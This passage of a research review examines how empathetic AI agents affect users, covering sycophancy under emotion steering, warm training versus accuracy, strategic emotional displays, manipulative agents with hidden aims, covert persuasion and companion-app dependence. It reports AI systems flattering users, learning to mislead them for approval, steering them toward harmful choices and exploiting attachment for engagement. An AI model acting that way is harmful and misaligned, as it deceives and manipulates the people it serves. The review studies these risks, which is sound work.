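Sofroniew and colleagues found a related effect without retraining a model. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding or subtracting one of their emotion vectors while it was writing. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but also harsher.

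In one test, a user says their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model explains that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggests a way to test the belief, and adds that the fear is real and worth talking to someone about. With more of the "loving" vector, it calls the paintings a gift and encourages the user to paint "with intention". With less, it rejects the belief more bluntly. Subtracting the "calm" vector makes it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist at once.

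This is good evidence that the model's internal representations of warm emotions influence how readily it agrees with people. But steering is a crude intervention that pushes the whole reply in one direction. Without steering, the same model acknowledged the user's fear and still corrected the belief.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenge the *Nature* study's explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the chatbot's original replies, without changing their tone. These models often got worse too. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14 points on a mathematics test and 9 on a test of common misconceptions. When it was instead trained to be warm using the same conversations, it gained 2 points in mathematics and again lost 9 on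 misconceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from training on conversations that differ greatly from the test questions.

They then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Warm training on these examples left Llama's scores on mathematics, misconceptions and trivia almost unchanged. This shows that the choice of training data can greatly reduce the accuracy lost through warm training, at least on factual questions.

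Warm training on the smaller set was followed by a drop in honesty. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes, the three models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. The researchers also trained models to vary their tone, answering mathematics questions directly, responding firmly to users who wanted agreement, and being warm to people seeking emotional support. These models scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases, and one scored 20 points higher than its original. The researchers didn't train a version with a neutral tone, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from warmth itself. The sycophancy test could reveal little further harm, because the original models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

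The two teams also used different controls. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a cold style, while Shi and colleagues kept ChatGPT's original wording. GPT-4o may have improved some of the older replies as it rewrote them, which would make the cold models look better. But Shi and colleagues retrained only small models, which seem easier to damage with any kind of training, while the *Nature* study found the same trade-off in much larger ones. Most likely, unsuitable data caused some of the errors and a uniformly warm style caused others.

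The teams also differ on the effect of users' emotions. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, models became more honest under pressure in all six set-ups tested, but less accurate in medical reasoning in five of them. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed emotional users to crisis support without answering their medical question, though a user frightened about a symptom may need both.

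These experiments suggest that the trade-off isn't inherent in warmth. Zhang and colleagues found that training on users' moods did not make the Qwen model endorse more at-fault posters when none of the simulated users sought validation. The effect of warmth also depends on when the model expresses it. Shi and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. Instructing it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones produced the best trivia score of the eight instructions they tried.

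Developers still can't reliably avoid the problem. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy directly, and the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who reward the agent for challenging them. Such training might produce an agent that can tell the candidate it is sorry her interview went badly and also that her answer to the first question was too long.

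## Changing what users do

An agent's reply can change what a user does as well as how she feels. If the agent looks pleased whenever the job candidate practises, she may conclude that it is on her side and practise more. If she trusts it, she may tell it more about herself and follow its advice more readily. The agent can also use information about her goals, for example by presenting another application as the quickest way to get the income she needs by spring. If she already means to practise on Wednesday evening, a reminder may be enough. A reminder mostly helps her carry out her own decision, but an agent can also use trust, emotional displays and information about her goals to serve somebody else.

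### Expressions as signals of intention

People use an agent's emotional displays to work out what it wants, through the reverse appraisal described earlier. *Reverse Appraisal* (De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) tested whether these inferences change people's own choices. Forty-eight people, mostly students, played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of two animated characters, and every point they earned improved their chance of winning $100. Both characters played the same fixed sequence for the first five rounds, then copied the participant's previous move. One character smiled when both players cooperated and looked angry when the participant exploited it, while the other never changed its expression.

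The researchers left out ten people who never saw the smile, though they report that including them gives the same pattern. The remaining 38 cooperated in 34% of rounds with the expressive character and 24% with the blank-faced one. Most of this difference came from the 25 people who met the blank-faced character first, whose rates were 39% and 26%. The 13 who met the expressive character first had rates of 24% and 21%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers compare this to the good cop, bad cop routine, in which people cooperate more with a friendly partner after a tough one.

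Showing emotion did not by itself make people cooperate more. In a second experiment, one character smiled when it exploited the participant and looked angry when the participant exploited it. The 30 people in the analysis cooperated with this character in 23% of rounds, the same rate as with a blank-faced one.

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had forty people each play against one of two virtual characters. The characters used the same expressions and differed only in when they showed them. The first smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while the second did the reverse. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first and 24% with the second. The difference would be hard to explain if smiles worked only by putting people in a good mood.

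In all these games, programmers had decided in advance which expression would follow each result, but participants responded as if the expressions were sincere. An agent that seems delighted when the candidate submits an application gives her a similar signal. The effect on her may be weaker because, unlike the players, she has no financial reason to care what her partner will do next.

### Choosing expressions for the agent's own gain

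If expressions influence people's choices, a program can select the expressions that benefit it most. Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, called this "social planning". They recorded people playing ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against each other over a video link, and kept the data from 296 players. They trained a model to predict whether a player would cooperate in the next round, given the moves so far and the other player's facial expression.

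The planning program used this model to simulate whole games. In each round it considered both possible moves and chose the expression e that maximised

P(opponent cooperates next | moves so far, e)

It then added up its winnings for every sequence of moves and chose the sequence with the highest total. Players earned 5 lottery tickets each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing.

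With a neutral face, the program did best by cooperating six times and defecting four times, which earned 70 tickets (6 × 5 + 4 × 10) out of a possible 100. With well-chosen expressions, mainly a broad smile with raised cheeks, it could defect eight times while the simulated opponent continued to cooperate, which earned 90 tickets (2 × 5 + 8 × 10).

The program played only against the prediction model, never against people. Including expressions barely improved the model's accuracy in predicting real players, from 74.2% to 74.4%. The planner could still gain 20 tickets because it searched for the expressions that the model responded to most strongly. Some of these responses may be errors in the model rather than weaknesses in people. A real opponent would probably notice that the smiling player kept cheating, although one person in the recorded games was exploited ten times. Hoegen and colleagues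 acknowledged that only a test against people could show how well the method works.

A modern agent can behave like this without an explicit planner. When Williams and colleagues rewarded a language model for users' approval, it learned through trial and error which users to mislead.

### Trust, disclosure and advice

Rapport can influence a user over a longer period. A user who feels close to an agent may tell it more, which the agent can then use in its advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of the user's questionnaire answers, and a third received no information about the user.

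How close participants felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, so people can evidently grow closer to an agent that remembers nothing about them. Personalisation affected how much participants disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, and these effects differed between the two personalised versions.

Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

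### Helping users carry out their own plans

Designers of health programs hope to use this kind of trust to help people change their habits. *I Can Help You Change!* (Lisetti, Amini and colleagues, 2013) presents a virtual counsellor for people who drink too much. It used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws attention to the gap between a person's goals and their behaviour. The program asked about the user's drinking, compared it with the norm, and offered options suited to the user's readiness to change. An animated character nodded, mirrored some of the user's facial expressions and paraphrased their answers.

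The researchers compared this counsellor with a character that showed no empathy and with a text-only version of the same program. On a scale from −2 to 2, users' average intention to use the program was 0.80 for the empathetic character, 0.12 for the other character and −0.45 for text. Users were also more willing to follow the empathetic character's advice (0.68) than advice from the other character (0.42) or the text version (0.18). However, the text version scored highest, at 0.10, on whether users felt they could disclose more to the program than to a human counsellor. The empathetic character scored −0.13 and the other character −0.42. An expressive face may increase trust but also make people feel watched.

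These ratings did not measure drinking. The evidence on drinking comes from research, cited by Lisetti and colleagues, on the older text program, the Drinker's Check-Up. Heavy drinkers who used it were drinking 50% less, on average, a year later. It is unclear how much of this drop the program caused, since people who seek help may cut down anyway. Still, the text program is the only version with evidence of changed behaviour, even though it was the one users least intended to use. The researchers expected an empathetic character to improve on it by keeping users engaged for longer, but their study did not test this.

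The evidence is better for a much easier action, signing a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The researchers counted only people who submitted their name and email address on the petition's website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

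The second experiment compared eight strategies. Asking people to make an "if-then" plan, which specifies when and where they will act, raised signing by 21.2 points. Facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, and the effect of emotional appeals was between these two. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

The model increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, while it changed opinions mainly among those who did not. It therefore seems to have worked partly by getting supporters to sign when they might otherwise never have got round to it. An agent could help the candidate in the same way by asking her when on Wednesday she will practise and what she will do if a friend calls. But practising takes much more effort than signing a petition, so the effect on her could be much smaller.

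### Choices that serve somebody else

An agent can look like a helpful adviser while pursuing a hidden goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an agent.

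One agent tried to help the user. A second secretly aimed to steer the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Outcome | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
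| Found the agent helpful (money) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful (emotional) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial choices, with 35.8% switching after talking to the helpful agent and 62.3% after talking to the agent with a hidden aim but no list of tactics. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim greatly increased the rate of harmful choices, and adding the list of tactics did not increase it further. A capable language model probably doesn't need such a list, because it has already learned how people persuade one another.

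Most users did not notice the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 8% to 10% of those who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 2.5% of those who talked to the helpful one. The agent with tactics relied most on making the user feel good, doing so in 46% of its replies in these scenarios. Ratings of helpfulness or warmth would therefore do little to expose such an agent.

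Participants had nothing at stake in these choices, so they may have accepted suggestions that they would have examined more carefully with their own money. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress, and such people may be easier to manipulate.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) included choices about real money. Agents instructed to manipulate reversed some participants' beliefs in finance, health and public policy, but had a clear effect on choices about money only in finance, where participants decided how much of a bonus to invest. Changing someone's mind about a health question did not reliably change what they did.

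Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, describe characters on Chinese video platforms that address older viewers as family and recommend products. They showed such videos to 372 people aged 65 and over and surveyed them. Viewers who felt more empathy for the characters expressed a stronger intention to buy. The survey didn't record purchases, and it can't show whether empathy caused the intention.

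An agent can be persuasive without being likeable. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes with one of eight agents raising money for a wildlife charity. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. They trusted the pessimistic agents less, considered them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to give them slightly more.

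This difference was very small and borderline significant (p = 0.05), and donations did not differ significantly across the eight agents overall. The charity was also fictional. The experiment is weak evidence that pessimism raises money, but it shows that an agent can lose some of a user's trust without losing donations.

### How large the effects can be

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI and professional canvassers could persuade people to donate to Save the Children. Participants had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.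 When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

These conditions favoured persuasion, because the researchers paid people to take part in a conversation about the charity and the sum at stake was small. Influence can be much weaker in everyday use, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was instructed to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

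Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, the first shift would be about 1 percentage point and the second about 21.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, so it had few opportunities to persuade. Even for users who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a full conversation. Covert persuasion also hurt users' opinion of the chatbot, which they rated as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend or continue using.

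A hidden instruction worked better when users were already discussing its subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. Secretly instructing the chatbot to present social media positively shifted their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This helps explain why the agents with hidden aims in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues were so much more effective. Their users had come to discuss the same decision that the agents were designed to influence. An empathetic agent is often in the same position, because people talk to it about their quarrels, purchases and career plans. The candidate may ask it directly whether to apply again, so it does not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. The result on basic income is therefore reassuring about propaganda in ordinary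 chatbots, but less so about personal advice.

### Empathy, information or personalisation

Information seems to matter more than empathy in changing opinions. In other experiments in their study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared language models with elite debaters on political issues. The models were more persuasive by 4 to 6 percentage points, even after the debaters had been coached. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed. These limits cut the model's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

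The limit also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points out of 100, and their feeling of being understood by 7. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions changed (R² = 0.89). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so an agent could persuade people by supplying many facts or by making many things up. The experiment does not rule out a role for empathy, since the slower, briefer model also seemed less understanding.

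Information is less closely linked to action than to opinion. In the first petition experiment, conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes in opinion (a correlation of 0.87) but not more signatures (−0.15). In the second, facts about the issue were the least effective strategy for getting signatures. Yet every strategy worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst, so no single technique seems essential. The kind of information may also matter. In the donation experiment, Claude had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve, which gives people a reason to act.

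The effect of empathy is harder to isolate. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, but also as better informed and more enjoyable to talk to. In the wildlife experiment, people who felt closer to the agent or more empathy for the cause gave more. But they reported these feelings after deciding how much to donate, and may have adjusted them to fit the decision. The emotional agents did not raise significantly more than the rational ones, but this comparison was a poor test of emotional appeals because, in a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to the pessimistic rational agents recognised their style as rational.

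The cooperation games are a better-controlled test because the agents chose moves by the same rule and differed only in their expressions. Expressions that suggested a willingness to cooperate changed users' behaviour, while those that suggested a wish to win did not. In these games, users seem to have treated displayed emotion as information about the agent's intentions, although that information was false.

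Evidence on whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which adapting political arguments to a person's demographics or initial opinion had only a small effect on persuasion. In another study they cite, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate.

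Neither kind of matching used information about what a person was trying to do that week, which an empathetic agent often has. The agent could tell the candidate that a £200 course covers the sort of question she froze on. This suggestion would probably influence her more than an advertisement adapted to her age or personality, whether or not the course was good.

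## Changing how users feel

An agent can improve the candidate's mood on the evening after her interview even if it doesn't change her behavior. Experiments give good evidence of this short-term relief, which is different from making her less lonely or depressed a month later. The best evidence of lasting benefit comes from an agent that researchers built for therapy, and the results for companion agents are much less encouraging.

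### How a conversation changes an emotion

Attention can comfort people before they receive any practical help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports several experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. The relief depended partly on how well the chatbot performed and especially on whether people felt heard. Validation probably helps in a similar way. If the agent treats the candidate's shame as reasonable, she may at least stop feeling ashamed of it.

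An agent can also prompt a user to reinterpret what happened, which psychologists call reappraisal. If an emotion comes from a person's appraisal of an event, a different appraisal should produce a different emotion. The candidate may think freezing on one question proved she can't do the job. If the agent asks about the other questions and she remembers answering most of them well, her shame may ease. She can keep the new interpretation after the conversation ends, so its effect could last longer than that of sympathy. Reappraisal could also do harm if the new interpretation is false.

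Distracting a user with a quiz or a story takes her mind off an interview without changing what she thinks of it. In the loneliness experiments, a conversation with a companion helped more than watching YouTube videos, and neither distraction nor the chance to talk about oneself fully explained the benefit.

Finally, an agent can pass on the mood it displays. In *Achieving affective human–virtual agent communication* (2020), Numata, Sato and colleagues showed 39 people an animated chick while scanning their brains. Participants reported a positive emotion when they smiled and the chick smiled back. When they only looked at the chick, its smile did not improve their mood significantly more than a neutral expression did, though a negative expression made them feel worse. Smiling at a chick that didn't react also felt worse than not smiling. A cheerful face therefore seems to lift people's mood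 mainly when it responds to something they did.

### Relief during a conversation

In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. In another, which lasted a week, users consistently felt less lonely just after using it. People also underestimated how much the companion would help them.

A virtual companion can relieve a user's loneliness repeatedly without producing a lasting change. Suppose a user's loneliness is 60 out of 100 before each evening's conversation and 50 afterwards. Measurements before and after every conversation will show a reliable drop of 10 points. But if loneliness returns to 60 by the next evening, the user is as lonely at the end of the week as at the start. To detect a lasting benefit, researchers have to measure users' loneliness well after a conversation and compare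 it with that of similar people who didn't have the companion.

### When people know a machine wrote the reply

How much a reply comforts people depends partly on who they think wrote it. Users of Koko liked the same replies less when they believed a machine had written them, and later research has found a similar effect with language models. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that AI-written replies made people feel closer to their partner than human-written ones did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI's replies as human.

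In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about participants or sharing their feelings. People may accept that a program understands their problem but doubt that it cares or shares their feelings.

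The animated chick is an exception, because participants' mood improved when it smiled back at them, whether they believed in that session that a person or a computer controlled it. Perhaps people respond to a smile before they think about who is controlling the character, while a sentence such as "I'm so sorry you went through that" makes them wonder who feels sorry for them.

Labeling an agent as AI weakens the comfort it gives but does not remove it. Users of companion apps generally know that they are talking to a program, and many still report relief. However, an agent could comfort people more by pretending to be human.

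### Trials that lasted weeks

The strongest evidence of lasting benefit comes from Therabot, a text-based agent that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental health problems. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, then measured everyone's symptoms after four and eight weeks.

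After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Across the three conditions, the groups differed by about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a mental health treatment.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression who used the chatbot, Therabot. The waiting-list group improved by about half as much over eight weeks, so much of the reduction would probably have happened anyway.

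A waiting list is also a weak comparison because people on it receive no attention and have no reason to expect improvement. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's therapeutic techniques. The result doesn't extend to companion apps either. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers warned that nobody had trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms.

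In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, studied a more ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. They defined emotional dependence by distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

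The current version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the conditions themselves changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore above average in the text group but about average in the engaging voice group. These two people may differ in other ways, so comparing them loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

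In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most worrying result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Nearly all participants used it lightly, and average dependence early in the trial was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness fell slightly across the conditions, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused the drop.

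In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran randomised trials with more than 3,000 people. They adjusted the model's activations, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors, to control how strongly it tried to form a social and emotional bond with its user. They could then compare different strengths, as a medical trial compares doses.

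People generally preferred a relationship-seeking model to a purely functional one, but they liked moderate relationship-seeking most. They began to resist when it was strong, perhaps because the model displayed too much emotion or claimed experiences it couldn't have had. Relationship-seeking models also seemed more personalised, by 13 percentage points, even to participants whose model had not been personalised.

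Over time, relationship-seeking models made users more distressed at separation and increased their desire for future companionship, while users felt less well understood. A month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological and social health. An agent can evidently make people want more of its company without making them better off. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, so these results are stronger evidence of causation than the link Fang and colleagues found between heavy use and loneliness.

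### Opening up to a companion

In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who were already using companions on Character.AI. They measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

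Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers therefore measured companionship in three ways, using people's main reason, their descriptions and their chats. Companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures (coefficients of −0.48, −0.32 and −0.27, where zero would mean no association). More intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being in the survey data, but not in the smaller chat sample.

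The study's best-known result is about self-disclosure, meaning how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with the chatbot. When the researchers classified people by their main reason for using chatbots, the estimated difference in well-being between companionship users and everyone else was

−0.28 − 0.38 × d

where d is a person's level of self-disclosure, in standard deviations above the average. At average disclosure the difference was −0.28. For people who disclosed one standard deviation more than average it was −0.66, and for people who disclosed one standard deviation less it was +0.10, which is close to no difference.

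The link between companionship and lower well-being is better supported than the claim that disclosure strengthens it. That claim rests on the 11.8% of people (about 133) who chose companionship as their main reason for use. The pattern was not significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their relationships instead, and they could not estimate it from the chats.

One possible reason for the pattern is that people who disclosed a lot to a companion often had serious problems to disclose. Among chats with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

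### Which came first

Companion use can correlate with low well-being even if companions have no effect on their users, because lonely people may be more likely to start using them. If 30% of 1,000 lonely people and 10% of 1,000 people who are not lonely start using a companion, and it doesn't change how lonely anyone is, then 75% of users will be lonely (300 of 400), compared with 44% of non-users (700 of 1,600).

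The companion could even be reducing loneliness despite the correlation. If it cured the loneliness of 50 of those 300 people, 62.5% of its users would still be lonely, well above the rate among non-users. A third factor can also produce the correlation. For example, a bereavement could both make somebody unhappy and lead them to talk to a chatbot at night. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and relationship status, but not for those they haven't. Yutong Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot establish cause. The title of an article from their own university, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is therefore stronger than the evidence.

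Following people over time only partly solves the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who were still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link.

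The effects were small. Starting with chatbot use one standard deviation more intense than average predicted, through continued use, well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The survey measured time with other people only at the follow-up, together with current chatbot use and well-being. The chatbot may therefore have replaced human company, or people who became unhappy during the year may have seen less of others and turned to the chatbot more. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, and those who had been happier or had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections can't recover the missing answers.

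Loneliness and the use of social chatbots most likely increase each other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness and loneliness predicted more use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found a relationship in both directions. If each does increase the other, even a small effect could matter for someone who uses a companion for years, though no trial has followed people for that long.

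### Attachment, addiction or something milder

Researchers also disagree about what to call a strong bond with an agent. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone. In one study it cites, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

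Others call it addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts on Reddit and distinguished addiction to escapist role-play, to artificial companions and to endless searches for information. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts that found all six standard components of behavioural addiction. Some people felt anxious or incomplete without the chatbot (withdrawal), needed to use it more and more to feel satisfied (tolerance), or quit and came back days or weeks later (relapse). The other three were inner conflict about using it, its growing importance in their lives, and using it to improve their mood. These posts show that some people have such experiences, but not how common they are, because people without a problem have little reason to post.

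*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Addiction requires signs such as losing control over a habit, neglecting other parts of life, or continuing despite harm. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

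That conclusion is about the quality of the evidence, so some users may still be attached or addicted. Many of the field's questionnaires can't establish whether they are. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers adapted some from scales for social media or smartphone addiction and wrote others themselves. Some of those they wrote ask about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, and may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer who panics when ChatGPT is down before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes a study that took the opposite approach and applied a theory of romantic love to people's relationships with ChatGPT.

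The records of the review's original literature search were lost, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their set of studies, and they don't claim it is complete. The review also covers work only up to 2025. The AI Security Institute's trials provide some evidence on one of the four signs of attachment, because relationship-seeking models increased distress at separation. But distress at losing something isn't enough to show attachment, since people also feel it when a favourite television series ends.

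"Emotional dependence" is a more useful term for most of these cases. It means relying on an agent for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user or displaces human contact. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* treats reliance, attachment and companionship as related to dependence but distinct. The amount of use is a poor indicator of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who use an agent equally often may be casually enjoying it, seeking a little extra reassurance, or relying on it to manage their emotions.

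### Who seems to benefit and who seems to lose

The evidence of benefit is strongest for people with depression, anxiety or eating problems who use an agent designed to treat those problems. People who feel lonely on a particular evening also seem to benefit, at least for that evening. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% felt a moderate to high level of social support from the chatbot. However, the survey included only Replika users, so it may have missed students who had found the chatbot useless and stopped using it.

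People with few close relationships are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but Yutong Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbots made up for the lack of those relationships. The gap in well-being between people with small and large social networks was about the same whether or not they used chatbots mainly for companionship. Dolan cites a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. In a survey of 277 companion users, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) found that how loneliness leads to intimacy with a companion depends on a person's attachment insecurity and age. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

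The same agent can also have opposite effects on different people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that the companions intensify whatever emotional state a user already has. This would explain why some users flourish and others get worse, but 30 interviews can't establish it. People who are doing badly may also simply describe everything in their lives more negatively.

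What the agent replaces may matter most. Talking to it at midnight probably does the candidate no harm if she still has dinner with a friend the next day. But if it comforts her so well that she cancels the dinner, she may be lonelier by the end of the month, even if she feels just as good that night.

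## How companion apps keep users attached, and the gravest harms

Most popular companion apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, and this income tends to grow with the time people spend in the app. An app may therefore earn more if the candidate cancels dinner and spends the evening talking to it. The app can also use its user model to predict which appeal will keep a particular person talking. When the candidate says goodnight, the agent could say it has just thought of a better answer to the interview question she froze on. A lonelier user might stay longer if the agent said it would miss him.

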